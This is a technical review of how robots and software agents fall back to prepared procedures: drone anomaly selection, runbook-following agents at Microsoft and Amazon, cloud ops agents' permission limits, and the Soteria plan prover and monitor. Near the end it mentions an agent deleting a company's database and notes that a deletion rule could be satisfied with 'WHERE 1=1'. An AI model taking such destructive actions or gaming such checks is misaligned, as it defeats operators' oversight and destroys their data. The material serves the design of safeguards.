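Sinha and colleagues first tested the detector on written descriptions of what a warehouse robot, a driverless taxi and an air taxi might see. The air taxi was the hardest case, with 18,400 scenarios. A detector using MPNet, an embedding model with only 110 million parameters, correctly classified 93% of them as normal or anomalous. GPT-4, then one of the strongest language models, got 75% right when it answered immediately and 86% when it reasoned first. The small model did better because it could compare each scene with the robot's experience. Its accuracy dropped when that experience covered fewer kinds of object.

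On the real drone's small computer, each check by the object detector and MPNet together took 0.053 seconds. Sinha and colleagues describe this as 20 checks a second, and 357 times faster than querying GPT-4 over the internet. GPT-4 took 18.9 seconds on average, but it was writing out its reasoning, while the check only measures how unfamiliar a scene is.

They then simulated 500 flights in which a dangerous anomaly appeared at a random moment. With AESOP, the drone always reached the region the model picked. A controller that started planning a recovery only after the model answered succeeded in 15% of flights. Another kept recovery paths ready but did not account for the model's delay. It succeeded in only 23% of flights because the regions within reach changed while it waited. A flight counted as a success if the drone reached the chosen region, even if that region was a bad choice.

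The real drone had to land on a red box, and its two fallbacks were to land on a blue box or hover in a holding zone. It went to the blue box when another drone was on the red one, and to the holding zone when drones were on both. An unfamiliar keyboard on the ground set off the detector, but the model output "continue" and the drone landed normally.

The last test used CARLA, a driving simulator, with scenes such as a stop sign printed on a billboard or a lorry carrying switched-off traffic lights. An anomaly detector built on Mistral, a larger embedding model, caught 95% of the anomalies with 5% false alarms after Sinha and colleagues corrected the list of objects in each scene. With the object detector's own lists, accuracy averaged about 70%, partly because the object detector had learned from real photographs and made errors on the simulator's images. On routes missing from the stored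 experience, false alarms rose to 19% even with corrected lists.

### How often the model chose wrongly

In the air-taxi test, Sinha and colleagues also gave the slow models a set of anomalies and asked whether to continue or fall back.

| Model | Dangerous anomalies where it continued | Harmless anomalies where it fell back |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, reasoning first | 11% | 10% |
| GPT-4, answering at once | 35% | 6% |
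| GPT-3.5 Turbo, reasoning first | 18% | 28% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, answering at once | 3% | 54% |
| Llama 2 (7B), answering at once | 48% | 46% |

GPT-4 made no mistakes in the simpler warehouse test, but it was too slow for the real drone, whose controller planned only 10 seconds ahead. The drone instead used GPT-3.5 Turbo, which took 3.1 seconds on average to answer. Sinha and colleagues set *K* to 4.3 seconds because 95% of its answers to 500 trial queries arrived within that time. No answer took longer during the flights, but the researchers did not specify what the drone should do if one did.

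The table doesn't show whether a model that fell back chose the right region, and Sinha and colleagues wrote that this needed further analysis. *Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025), which shares some researchers with that study, measured how well a model made this kind of choice for a small autonomous boat. A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, received a camera image overlaid with up to 15 short, numbered paths. It could pick one or have the boat hold its position until a person took over. At least eleven people judged the same options in 40 harbour scenes with fires, warning signs, divers' flags or someone in the water.

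The best model, GPT-5 with little reasoning, chose an option that the raters found acceptable in 27 scenes and one of their favourites in 19. Always holding position would have been acceptable in 18 scenes and a favourite in 15. The size of the model's advantage is uncertain with so few scenes. Its choice was unacceptable in about a third of them, and it took 16 seconds to answer, whereas holding position needs no model.

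Models described the scenes better than they chose paths, but they often overlooked the small divers' flags or mistook them for ordinary buoys. Such mistakes matter because the software had checked only that each path stayed on open water and clear of obstacles, so an approved path could still lead over a diver or towards a fire. In the ten fire scenes, keeping course would have brought the boat 4.3 metres closer to the fire on average within a minute, while the model's choices took it 3.5 metres further away.

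Newer models would probably choose better, but the boat test still suggests that a selector's accuracy should be measured separately from how well the model describes a scene and how reliably the machine carries out the choice.

### When every prepared region is unsafe

AESOP's holding zone served as the last resort when both boxes were taken. It works as long as the air there is clear and the battery lasts. If smoke from the burning roof had drifted over the field, the car park and the holding zone, the model would have had no safe option to choose, because no number means "none of these". It could have continued towards the fire or picked an unsafe region, and the controller would have flown the drone there. The proof guarantees that the drone arrives, but the region's safety depends on the engineers who prepared it and the model that picked it.

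The boat had a similar gap. Its camera faced forwards, so the numbered paths never included a safe route behind the boat. The best available choice might then be to hold position, which is a poor response to a nearby fire.

In *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning*, Ganai, Sinha and colleagues (2025) object that regions fixed in advance are impractical when so many things can go wrong. Their system, FORTRESS, finds fallback destinations while the robot is working. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes AESOP as selecting a fallback and FORTRESS as synthesising one.

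People still write general strategies for FORTRESS, such as landing on an empty flat roof. During normal flight, a vision-language model looks for places that fit, and the software stores their coordinates. A second model lists dangers to expect, such as people nearby or high temperatures. This takes several seconds or more, but FORTRESS does it before anything goes wrong. After an alarm, FORTRESS takes about 1.3 seconds to compare the surroundings with the listed dangers and plan a path that avoids them. If it finds no safe path to one place, it tries the others and then the next strategy.

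In simulated flights over a city, FORTRESS found and completed a safe landing on a roof more than 90% of the time. It failed when every roof had a hazard on it. Ganai and colleagues tested only roof landings, so a second strategy, such as landing in a park, might have covered some of those cases. They also ran a version of AESOP that received the same landing places but did not check for hazards, and it planned paths close to a fire engine and a rooftop party.

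The drawback is that nobody approves the particular roof. As in Black-Box Simplex, software checks each plan just before the robot needs it, but it does so by judging whether a description resembles a listed danger, which is less reliable than simulating a machine's motion. When a four-legged robot explored a room under construction, the best version wrongly flagged 2% of the safe descriptions and missed 18% of the hazardous ones, which the robot would have treated as safe places to go.

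A robot can also fill its library with places it has already been. In *SafeLoop* (2026), a robot arm stores safe positions as it works, and a selector chooses whether to carry on, store the current position or return to an earlier one. This reduced hazards by 56–75%, depending on the model that controlled the arm. The approach suits an arm at a workbench better than a drone, because a place the drone left, such as a roof, may since have caught fire.

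### How often the fallback runs

A selector can avoid every accident by falling back whenever it is unsure. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (Zhong, Liu and Wang, 2026) therefore argues that developers should report both a robot's collision rate and how often it uses its fallbacks.

In their design, a robot proposes several actions, and a fixed program called a shield rejects those that break physical safety rules. One rule is that the robot must still be able to brake safely afterwards. A learned model ranks the proposals, but it cannot overrule the shield. If the shield rejects all of them, the robot goes through four fallbacks in order:

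1. It stops.
2. It backs up to the last state in which it had a permitted action.
3. It generates a larger set of proposals.
4. It asks a person to take over by remote control.

No model selects among these, because the order is fixed. Zhong and colleagues compared several versions in simulation, with 600 runs each.

| Version | Tasks completed | Collisions | Robot got stuck | Fallback used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
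| Robot's own choice | 54% | 18% | 12% | 0% |
| Shield only | 55% | 4% | 17% | 11% |
| Ranking only | 59% | 9% | 10% | 0% |
| Shield and ranking | 62% | 3% | 9% | 8% |
| Shield and random choice | 31% | 7% | 22% | 12% |

Choosing at random behind a shield had fewer collisions than ranking without one, but completed only about half as many tasks. The shield alone prevented most collisions but left the robot stuck more often. Adding the ranking made both collisions and getting stuck less common, since a robot that starts with better actions needs its fallbacks less. The table would be more useful if it split the fallback figure by step, as Zhong and colleagues recommend, because backing up for a second is much less disruptive than calling a person.

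The same measure would help in judging AESOP. Suppose a drone meets 1,000 anomalies, of which 100 are dangerous. At the error rates of GPT-4 with reasoning, it would fall back in 89 of the dangerous cases and 90 of the harmless ones, so about half of its diversions would be unnecessary. If only 10 of the 1,000 were dangerous, about 99 of its 108 diversions would be unnecessary. At an accuracy of 90%, the share of diversions that needlessly interrupt the drone's task therefore depends heavily on how many anomalies are dangerous.

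### A fallback for the selector

If the selector fails to give a usable answer, the boat holds its position and notifies the operator. *An Explainable Agentic AI Framework for Distribution System Load Restoration* (Chowdhury and Li, 2026) describes a system that restores electricity after an outage and uses a scoring rule instead. Doing nothing is a worse default there because it leaves homes and hospitals without power.

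At each step, ordinary software lists the actions possible in the current state of the grid, such as reconnecting a group of customers or repairing a line. Agents running on GPT-5.4 combine these actions into several plans. A simulator tests each plan for unsafe voltages and overloaded lines, an agent picks one, and the system carries out only that plan's first action before planning again. This system restricts the primary plan, as well as recoveries, to the listed actions.

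If an agent returns nothing, or names an action outside the list, the system rejects the answer. For a missing or invalid final choice, it picks the plan with the highest score

*S* = λ₁*L* + λ₂*N* − λ₃*V* − λ₄*I*,

where *L* is the restored load weighted by priority, *N* is the number of critical loads restored, and *V* and *I* measure the violations of voltage and line limits. The operator sets the weights. If the first two are 1 and the last two are 10, a plan with *L* = 3, one critical load and no violations scores 4. A plan with *L* = 3.5, two critical loads and one voltage violation scores −4.5, so the rule picks the first.

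Chowdhury and Li tested the system on simulated grids. On the largest, with ten steps allowed, it restored a weighted load of 3.23, compared with 2.47 for a conventional search method. The agents' answers on that grid were all valid, so the scoring rule was never used. The rule would not catch a valid but poor choice. The simulator check catches some of these, because the system cancels any action that would break the grid's limits, but a safe action that reconnects the wrong neighbourhood first would still go through.

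## Runbooks for cloud outages, followed by people and by agents

The grid-restoration software works out possible repairs from the current state of the grid, whereas engineers at cloud companies write their fallback library by hand. Its entries are runbooks, written procedures for diagnosing and fixing a known kind of failure. *AutoTSG* (Shetty, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) reports that Microsoft had more than 50,000 runbooks, which it calls troubleshooting guides, and that over 60,000 engineers used them every month. People followed these guides long before agents did, so there is a fair amount of evidence about where such a library falls short.

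### A guide for drops in availability

*StepFly* (Mao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical guide at Microsoft. Each step has a short title, instructions (often with commands or database queries), expected results, and rules for choosing the next step. A guide ends at one or more termination points, where the engineer may have found the cause or only learned that the problem lies outside the guide.

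One of their examples is for drops in the availability of a large online service. The trigger is an alert from the monitoring system, and the engineer on call then works through four checks:

1. Search the service's logs for the type of error that is increasing most.
2. Compare it with a list of known errors. If it is on the list, the diagnosis is finished.
3. Find out whether a change to the code caused the drop. The engineer looks for a deployment in progress, finds the code changes in it, retrieves the full record of the error, and checks whether the error comes from a file that somebody has just changed. If it does, the guide recommends undoing the deployment.
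4. Find out whether another service, on which this one depends, caused the drop. The engineer compares the availability of the two services over time. If they are closely correlated, the ticket goes to the other service's team.

If no deployment is in progress, or the one in progress contains no relevant change, the engineer skips the rest of the third check and goes to the fourth. If the fourth check finds no close correlation, the guide ends without an answer, and an engineer has to investigate further and is free to improvise.

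Following the guide by hand is slow. The first check alone uses a 51-line query, and the engineer has to copy 11 values into it from the incident report.

In about 72.7% of the incidents handled with this guide, the cause turned out to be the other service. The guide therefore reaches a diagnosis in at least 73% of the incidents that engineers use it for, as long as the fourth check is right. That check uses the Pearson correlation. If *xᵢ* and *yᵢ* are the availability of the two services at time *i*, and *x̄* and *ȳ* are their averages, it is

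*r* = Σ(*xᵢ* − *x̄*)(*yᵢ* − *ȳ*) / √[Σ(*xᵢ* − *x̄*)² Σ(*yᵢ* − *ȳ*)²].

The result, *r*, is close to 1 if the two services get better and worse together, whatever the cause. If a network fault hit both at once, *r* would also be high, and the ticket would go to a team that had nothing to fix.

### What is missing from 50,000 guides

Shetty and colleagues collected 428 comments that engineers had left on 394 guides over four months, and sorted them by subject.

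| Subject of the comment | Share of comments |
|---|---|
| Missing information | 32.24% |
| Broken links | 13.32% |
| Incorrect information | 11.21% |
| Hard to read | 10.28% |
| Hard to use or navigate | 10.05% |
| Empty page | 7.24% |
| Out of date | 6.54% |
| Not relevant to the problem | 3.97% |
| Other | 5.14% |

These are shares of comments, so they don't show that a third of the guides lack information. People mostly comment when something has annoyed them, and 86% of the comments came with a thumbs-down. We also learn little from the comments about failures that have no guide, because there is no page to comment on. However, in an internal survey, Microsoft's developers chose the quality and coverage of the guides as the worst of 19 aspects of being on call.

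Shetty and colleagues also tracked which guides engineers opened during incidents. Of about 4,800 guides in use over the four months, 47% were used in at least two incidents, including six that were used in more than 100 each. The other 53% were used in only one, which suggests that each further guide a team writes will cover fewer failures than the last. Only 30 guides were linked to outages, the most severe class of incident, compared with 1,893 for the next class down. Outages are rarer, but Shetty and colleagues add that they may need deeper analysis. The most harmful failures may therefore have the least coverage.

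Engineers resolved incidents in the two most severe classes in about 13 hours on average with a guide and 19 hours without one. Some of that difference probably isn't due to the guides, since a failure common enough to have a guide is likely to be easier to fix.

Mao and colleagues later studied 92 guides from nine teams in more detail. They chose guides that engineers used often and that relied only on common data sources, so these should be better than average and easier to automate. Most had between 5 and 15 steps, and the longest had about 30. Two people checked each guide line by line for defects:

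- Unclear instructions made up 37.4% of the defects. Often the guide did not describe the action, or it gave a condition that nobody could measure.
- Faulty database instructions made up 27.2%, mostly queries with fixed values, such as the time range of an old incident.
- Unclear handling of data made up 20.4%. A typical example is a step that uses a value without explaining where to get it.
- Poor layout made up 9.9%, and unclear or wrong next steps made up 5.1%.

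An experienced engineer can often fill such gaps from memory, but an agent has to guess, so it ends up improvising within a procedure that people have supposedly approved. The fixed time range is especially awkward because the query runs without an error and returns real data from the wrong day. Mao and colleagues concluded that most of the guides were not ready for automation.

### How StepFly turns a guide into a graph

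Shetty and colleagues' AutoTSG broke guides into commands, queries and instructions so that engineers could convert them into executable notebooks. StepFly first uses a language model to mark likely defects in the guides for their writers to correct. In a test on the 92 guides, the model found 78% of the defects that people had labelled.

A model then turns each guide into a directed acyclic graph, a diagram of steps joined by arrows that never lead back to an earlier step. An arrow can have a condition attached, such as "no deployment in progress". When a step finishes, the arrows leaving it become enabled if their conditions hold and disabled if they don't. A step can start once every arrow leading into it has been enabled or disabled and at least one is enabled.

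A scheduler applies these rules and assigns each step to an executor, an agent that may work only on that step. The executor judges which conditions hold, so the language model chooses the branch at every fork, but only from those in the guide.

StepFly also extracts the guide's database queries in advance and turns each one into a small program with blanks. During an incident, the executor fills in the blanks but cannot change the rest. Queries made up about 36% of the text in the 92 guides, and models that wrote the queries themselves tended to ignore the template, drop conditions or make syntax errors.

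When converting 15 guides into graphs, the model found more than 99% of the steps, but about 9% of the arrows it drew were wrong and it missed about 4% of the real ones. It extracted 251 of 258 queries correctly, and the other seven had stray backslashes or similar characters. Mao and colleagues have the guides' authors review the graphs, which is much less work than reviewing a full program.

The rules can also end a run too early, because the scheduler disables every arrow leaving a step that still fails after several retries. If the tool that lists deployments is down during a drop in availability, the third check fails, the fourth never starts, and the run ends without testing the cause behind 73% of these incidents. An engineer following the same guide would go on to the fourth check.

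Mao and colleagues reduced this problem while trying to save time. They edited a few sentences of the guide so that the second, third and fourth checks, which don't depend on each other, all start together. A failure in the third no longer stops the fourth from starting. On seven guides that allowed this kind of change, running steps in parallel cut the time by 51% on average.

### Following a guide correctly

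In their main test, Mao and colleagues used 80 past incidents and the same 15 guides, after experienced engineers had revised them. A run counted as a success only if the agent took the same path through the guide and reached the same conclusion as the engineers' reference answer. They compared StepFly with ReAct, in which a single agent alternates between reasoning and using tools, and TaskWeaver, in which one agent plans and another writes code. Both also used the revised guides.

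| Method | Success with GPT-4.1 | Success with GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 71.3% | 61.3% |
| TaskWeaver | 80.0% | 68.1% |
| StepFly without prepared queries | 91.9% | 73.8% |
| StepFly | 94.4% | 84.4% |

The smaller model did better with StepFly than the larger one did with TaskWeaver. The prepared queries added 10.6 percentage points for the smaller model and 2.5 for GPT-4.1. ReAct often output its next step and then stopped before taking it, while TaskWeaver's most common mistake was carrying out the wrong step. Current models would probably make fewer such errors than these models from 2025, so the graph may now help less.

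Written procedures also helped an agent locate faults in a test system. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports that Flow-of-Action, a system that follows standard procedures, located 64.01% of faults, compared with 35.50% for an unconstrained ReAct agent. The restricted agent did better here, although the first section's formula treats restriction to approved procedures as a disadvantage. Researchers had injected the faults, however, so the result is weak evidence about failures that nobody has seen before.

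StepFly's 94% success rate measures how reliably an agent follows existing guides that engineers have just cleaned up, not what share of incidents have guides. A run that correctly ends with "call an engineer" counts as a success, even though the agent has diagnosed nothing. Suppose a service has guides for 60% of its incidents. An agent that follows them correctly 94.4% of the time would handle about 57% of all incidents properly. Eliminating its mistakes would raise that to 60%, while writing guides for another 10% of incidents would raise it to about 66% at the current error rate.

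At Microsoft, more than 170 monitors trigger a prototype of StepFly hundreds of times a week. Mao and colleagues report that it has cut the median time to mitigate an incident by about 34%, but they describe no comparison group. The prototype mostly reads logs and other data, and engineers review its conclusions before changing anything.

### Writing new guides from old incidents

If missing guides are the main problem, a company could have a model write them. *FixItFlow* (Unnikrishnan, Goel and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, tested at Microsoft, that generates guides from the comments engineers left while working on past incidents. It uses only resolved incidents with at least six such comments. A language model summarises each incident, groups similar ones, and writes a guide with sections on symptoms, diagnosis and mitigation.

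To prevent the model from inventing commands, FixItFlow requires it to copy each one exactly from an engineer's comment. If an engineer wrote only "restarted the service", the guide has to mention the restart without giving a command. This is a sensible rule for a library of approved procedures, but it leaves some guides incomplete. A copied command can also be wrong. The engineer may have tried it without success, or it may contain the server name or time range from the old incident.

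Unnikrishnan and colleagues asked 26 engineers to rate the guides. Of these engineers, 61.5% rated clarity positively, but only 42.3% did so for factual accuracy and 23.1% for completeness. With so few respondents, the 95% confidence interval for completeness runs from 11% to 42%. Overall, 19.2% were satisfied with the guides.

Thirteen engineers also answered whether they would adopt the new guide with minor edits, and it seems that three said yes. The published table gives an average of 0.23, which matches three "yes" answers out of 13 if yes counted as 1 and no as 0. The table also gives 0% positive answers, but this may well be an artefact, because it counts the top two ratings on a scale as positive and a yes-or-no question has no such ratings. Three out of 13 is still a poor result for a guide that engineers could edit first.

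Unnikrishnan and colleagues also report that engineers resolved incidents 2.3 times faster when a guide was available. This comparison covers guides in general, so it doesn't show that FixItFlow's guides have the same effect. It also has the same weakness as the 13- and 19-hour figures above.

### Seventeen weeks with an Amazon team

D'Antonio and Xie (2025), in *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation*, tried a slower method at Amazon, where an agent suggests changes to a runbook and people decide whether to make them. The team of eight engineers ran an online data reporting service. For the first eight weeks, an agent read each new ticket, searched the runbook and past tickets, and posted advice, usually in under a minute. For the next nine weeks, a second agent also compared what the engineers had done on each closed ticket with the runbook and suggested edits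 to fill the gaps.

Over the 17 weeks, the runbook grew by a third, from 61,392 to 81,858 words. The study had no control group, but its weekly figures can be used to compare the two phases.

| | First 8 weeks | Last 9 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested edits after each ticket | No | Yes |
| Tickets | 77 | 155 |
| Words added to the runbook | 14,270 | 5,966 |
| Runbook changes sent for review | 28 | 21 |
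| Changes per 100 tickets | 36 | 14 |
| Average days to close an alarm ticket | 4.2 | 4.7 |

Most of the runbook's growth happened before the second agent started work. The team may have filled the obvious gaps first, and it had less time to write in the second phase because it had twice as many tickets. These figures give no evidence that the suggested edits made the runbook grow faster. D'Antonio and Xie saw a downward trend in the time to resolve tickets, but the averages for the two phases don't support it. The 232 tickets also represent fewer than 232 separate incidents, because one fault can set off several alarms.

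The engineers liked the system and wanted to keep it. While reviewing its suggestions, they caught at least one bad one, which was to check a log file that did not exist. D'Antonio and Xie also advise against letting the agent read its own earlier advice, because it can use a wrong answer as evidence for its next answer.

In a few incidents, the cause was new. One came from a rogue internal software library that no runbook mentioned. The agent found a loosely related page on dependency problems, which did not help. The engineer on call solved the problem by intuition and then wrote a runbook for it. FixItFlow would also have needed somebody to solve the problem first, so both methods can prepare a team for a repeat of a failure but not for its first occurrence.

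### How much agents may change

Most of these agents only give advice. Zhao and colleagues examined 22 operations systems built on language models and classified each by the highest level of authority it had exercised in a test. Fourteen gave advice, six could also choose what data to collect, and only two could change the systems they managed.

Nissist and STRATUS restrict their actions in different ways. Nissist, which works from Microsoft's troubleshooting guides, carries out only the actions that its tools support and hands the rest to the engineer on call. STRATUS can act more freely but must be able to undo what it does. Its safety guarantee assumes that every undo works and that nobody else changes the system at the same time. The second condition is hard to ensure when several teams are working on an outage. Researchers tested Nissist with 20 engineers on five incidents, and STRATUS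 only on benchmarks. Zhao and colleagues found no controlled evidence that either system improves outcomes in production. They recommend "reversible, high-level actions with machine-checkable contracts" over broader access to the command line.

Commercial products have moved faster. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, sells an operations agent called Ops Agent, which until recently was DevOps Agent. AWS's *Document history* shows that the company documented the agent's ability to make changes on 25 August 2026. Takayama (2026), in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations*, tested it that week and quotes the official documentation, which describes four limits:

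- The customer sets the most that the agent could ever do in an account.
- AWS keeps a list of supported operations, and the agent cannot perform any others.
- The agent refuses to delete resources or loosen the limits on its own permissions, even if the customer allows it.
- A person must approve every change. The agent then receives temporary credentials that work only for that operation on that resource.

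None of these confines the agent to approved runbooks. Customers can add their runbooks as "skills", which AWS says make the agent's work more consistent. AWS's *DevOps Agent Runbooks* explains how to switch a runbook off. Doing so removes its guidance, but the agent can still carry out the same operations.

Takayama first broke a demonstration system by deleting a firewall rule that let an application reach its database. The agent investigated and proposed a plan that included adding a rule, but it could not carry out the plan because that operation was not on AWS's list. He then created a network routing fault. The repair required adding a route, which was an operation on the list, and the system recovered after he approved the change. Two demonstrations are far too few to estimate how many repairs the list covers, and AWS may have extended it since.

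A list of operations also differs from a list of procedures in leaving the order open. Suppose an agent proposes to send all traffic to a backup server and then restart that server. Both operations could be on the list, and each is harmless in the right circumstances, but together they take the service down. The writer of a runbook considers the whole sequence in advance, whereas with Ops Agent the person who approves the changes has to notice the problem during the outage. On 2 December, AWS added documentation for mitigation plans that run one stage at a time and can include manual steps and ways to undo changes. These plans should make the sequence easier to check. The person approving one has much the same role as the decision module in Black-Box Simplex, which checks each plan just before the machine may need it.

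An older AWS feature comes closer to a library of approved fallbacks. According to AWS's *Reviewing and executing suggested runbook remediations for CloudWatch investigations*, it can suggest automated runbooks that AWS maintains. A person has to accept its explanation of the problem before running one.

Microsoft gives its Azure SRE Agent more freedom. According to Microsoft's *execute mitigations*, the agent can run any command in Azure's command-line tool that its permissions allow, except commands that delete things or access stored keys. Customers can require approval for each change or let the agent act without it. They can also upload a runbook, from which the agent builds its own plan.

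Both companies' agents would have refused a direct request like the one that deleted PocketOS's database. They differ in how they handle harmful operations that nobody thought to forbid. AWS's agent can't perform them unless somebody has put them on the list of allowed operations, while Microsoft's can unless somebody has blocked them or withheld the permission.

### Flight 1549 and the wrong checklist

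Pilots have used written emergency procedures for much longer than cloud engineers have, and one of the best-known arguments for improvisation comes from aviation. On 15 January 2009, US Airways Flight 1549, an Airbus A320, struck a flock of geese shortly after leaving New York's LaGuardia Airport and lost almost all thrust in both engines at about 2,800 feet. Captain Chesley Sullenberger landed it on the Hudson River about three and a half minutes later, and all 155 people on board survived.

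The crew had a checklist for the failure of both engines. According to the 2010 accident report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the checklist's designers had assumed that the engines would fail above 20,000 feet, where a crew has time to try restarting them several times. First Officer Jeffrey Skiles got through only part of the checklist before the aircraft reached the water.

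Sullenberger almost immediately started the auxiliary power unit, a small engine in the tail that supplies electricity, without waiting to reach that step in the checklist. The NTSB judged this critical because it kept the flight computers in their normal mode, which helps prevent a stall.

A strictly closed library would have worked badly here. If the checklist had been a StepFly graph, the scheduler would not have started the power unit until the earlier steps were finished. If the checklist had required the aircraft to be above 20,000 feet, it would not have applied, and no other entry fitted better. Stopping to call somebody, a software agent's usual last resort, was not possible either.

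However, Sullenberger took an action that was already approved, only out of order. A library could permit this by attaching conditions to each step and letting the selector start any step whose conditions hold. Even ten steps can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, so engineers could not vet every order and would have to make sure that each step was safe whenever its conditions were met. That is feasible for starting a power unit, but harder for operations like restarting a server, where the effect depends on what came before.

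Sullenberger's choice of the river is harder to reproduce. He considered returning to LaGuardia and then landing at Teterboro in New Jersey, and decided he could reach neither. The drone system AESOP could have chosen the river only if engineers had prepared the river as a landing site.

One successful flight can't establish how often improvisation works. People remember Flight 1549 because it ended well, and Sullenberger had nearly 20,000 hours of flying experience. The case does show that a library can fail even in a partly foreseen emergency, because the checklist for losing both engines was written for a higher altitude. The NTSB recommended that manufacturers write one for low altitude, much as the Amazon engineer wrote a runbook after solving a problem that had none.

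## Soteria, an agent that plans from verified procedures

Engineers can't vet every order in which an agent might carry out ten approved steps, but a program can check the one order that the agent wants to use. He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, apply this idea to language-model agents that use software tools to handle customer requests and office work. Their system, published in November 2026, has four parts:

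- a library of sub-plans, which are standard procedures such as cancelling a reservation or issuing a refund;
- a planner, a language model that combines sub-plans and single tool calls into a plan for each request;
- a prover, which checks the whole plan against the company's rules before the agent acts;
- a monitor, which checks each tool call as the agent works and blocks any call that would break a rule.

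The same language model also carries out the plan, acting as the executor. Soteria's library also supplies the primary plan, unlike a runbook, which is used only after something has failed.

### What people approve

To set up Soteria for an airline, a language model reads the airline's policy and the descriptions of its tools, then drafts rules and tool contracts. A rule restricts the sequence of tool calls, for example by requiring a check before an action. A tool contract covers a single call. For a payment tool, it might require a positive amount and a valid payment method, and guarantee that the tool returns a confirmation number. People then go through the policy clause by clause, correct the drafts and add anything missing.

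A language model also helps write the sub-plans. The prover checks and approves them, so people approve only the rules. This saves a lot of reading, but a sub-plan can still do harm in any way the rules don't cover.

Each sub-plan has its own contract, which states what the sub-plan needs and what it guarantees. The cancellation sub-plan needs a valid reservation number and guarantees that it either cancels the reservation or leaves it unchanged. When a customer wants to cancel a trip and get a refund, the planner can put the refund sub-plan after the cancellation sub-plan. The prover has already checked the steps inside each sub-plan, so it only has to check that the two contracts fit together.

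### Cancelling an airline reservation

Suppose a customer asks the airline's agent to cancel reservation RES123. In a simplified version of the policy, the agent may cancel only if the customer booked within the last 24 hours and has not yet flown any part of the trip. The planner drafts this plan:

1. Look up the reservation.
2. Calculate how long ago the customer booked.
3. If it was at most 24 hours ago, cancel the reservation. Otherwise, refuse.

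The plan never checks whether the customer has flown. It would usually still give the right result, since few people fly within a day of booking. But the airline's cancellation tool does not enforce the policy, so it would have cancelled the reservation even if the customer had flown.

In logical notation, the rule that the plan breaks is

∀*c* ∈ Cancel, ∃*c*′ ∈ NoFlown: *c*′ ≺ *c*, *id*(*c*′) = *id*(*c*), *result*(*c*′) = true.

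Every call that cancels a reservation must come after a call that checked the same reservation for flown flights and found none.

Soteria uses an existing prover called Dafny, which follows every path through the plan and keeps a log of the calls on each. The path that ends in a refusal contains no cancellation, so the rule holds there. The other path has one cancellation in its log and no check for flown flights, so the rule fails. Soteria rejects the plan before the agent acts on the reservation and sends the planner the rule that failed. The planner can then add the missing check after the first step.

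In the main tests, the planner could retry up to eight times. If the prover still can't verify every rule, Soteria uses the plan that came closest and warns the executor about the unverified rules.

### The three properties

For each step *s*, the prover builds a formula Σ(*s*) that describes everything that could be true when the agent gets there, rather than trying the plan on sample reservations. In the example, the formula allows any booking age after the second step, but only ages up to 24 hours on the branch that cancels. The prover uses these formulas to establish three properties.

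**Every tool call meets its conditions.** If the plan calls tool *a* on a branch with condition *g*, the prover has to show that

Σ(*s*) ∧ *g* ⇒ *Pₐ*,

where *Pₐ* is what the tool's contract requires of its inputs.

**The plan can't get stuck.** It must be possible to reach every step, and at a fork with conditions *g*₁ to *gₙ*, at least one branch must always be open:

Σ(*s*) ⇒ *g*₁ ∨ … ∨ *gₙ*.

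The example passes because every booking is either at most 24 hours old or older than that. If the planner had written "less than 24" and "more than 24", a booking exactly 24 hours old would fit neither branch, and the prover would reject the plan. Soteria also rejects plans that loop back to an earlier step.

**Every path obeys the policy.** All the rules must hold at every point where the plan can end. Some rules restrict where a value can come from. For example, a refund amount may have to come from the reservation record, so that the model can't make one up. The prover enforces this by tracking which tool results contributed to each value. Other rules require a later action, such as reading a file back after writing it, and the prover checks that every path includes it.

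All three proofs depend on accurate tool contracts, much as simplex depends on an accurate model of the machine. Soteria compares each tool's result with its contract and aborts if they don't match. This check would catch a cancellation that left the reservation active, but not a tool that wrongly reported that a passenger had not flown, because the contract allows that answer.

### What happens after a block

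Soteria presents the plan as a flowchart and removes branches as results come in, so if the booking turns out to be 26 hours old, the branch that cancels it disappears. By default, the executor doesn't have to follow the plan and can call any tool at any time. Before each call runs, the monitor adds the call to the record of earlier calls and checks whether the longer record would break a rule.

If the executor tries to cancel without checking for flown flights, the monitor blocks the call and reports the missing check. The executor can then run the check and try again. If the check shows that the customer has already flown, no further call will make the cancellation acceptable, so the executor has to look for another branch in the plan, which here is to refuse the request.

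Sometimes the plan has no other branch. The executor then reasons for itself, using the plan and the reason for the block. This makes improvised recovery the last resort, so the library isn't closed. The monitor still checks every improvised call against the rules, though it does not require the agent to submit a recovery plan first. (ARGUS, another system from November 2026, is built around checking the agent's own recoveries.)

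An improvising agent's safety therefore depends on how complete the rules are. The 41 rules that He and colleagues wrote for office and system administration tasks ban commands such as "rm -rf", which deletes whole folders, and database queries that drop a table. None of them covers a web request that deletes a storage volume, so the PocketOS agent could still have sent its request to Railway. These rules were meant for a benchmark, not PocketOS, but any list of forbidden actions is likely to have similar gaps. One rule requires every database deletion to contain a WHERE clause, which normally limits the deletion to certain rows. An agent could satisfy this rule with "WHERE 1=1", which matches every row.

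### The strict mode

An appendix describes a strict mode for high-stakes work, in which Soteria runs only fully proved plans and the executor can make only the calls that the plan allows at the current step. If the executor tries to cancel RES123 when the next step is to check whether any flights have been flown, the software blocks the call and lists the permitted ones. Strict mode would also have blocked the PocketOS deletion, even without a rule about volumes, unless the plan included it.

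This is close to a closed library. The main difference is that the model assembles the plan for each request, so no person has seen that particular combination of steps. A plan may also leave some choices to the model, such as which flights to offer, but the model's answer must satisfy a condition in the plan.

The strict mode also blocks harmless actions. If the customer asks the agent to cancel RES123 and look up a second reservation, but the plan covers only the cancellation, the software blocks the lookup. The default mode allows it because it breaks no rule. Tool failures are another problem, because when a permitted call fails, the executor receives the error and stays at the same step to try again. If the service that checks for flown flights went down for an hour, the agent would have no approved way around it.

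He and colleagues report no test results for the strict mode, so it is unknown how much this mode reduces the agent's capability. One of their experiments, on the airline tasks, gives a rough idea of part of the reduction. After all the retries, 3 of 68 plans (4%) were still not fully proved, and the strict mode would not have run them. Blocking harmless calls would reduce capability further.

### Other systems that block tool calls

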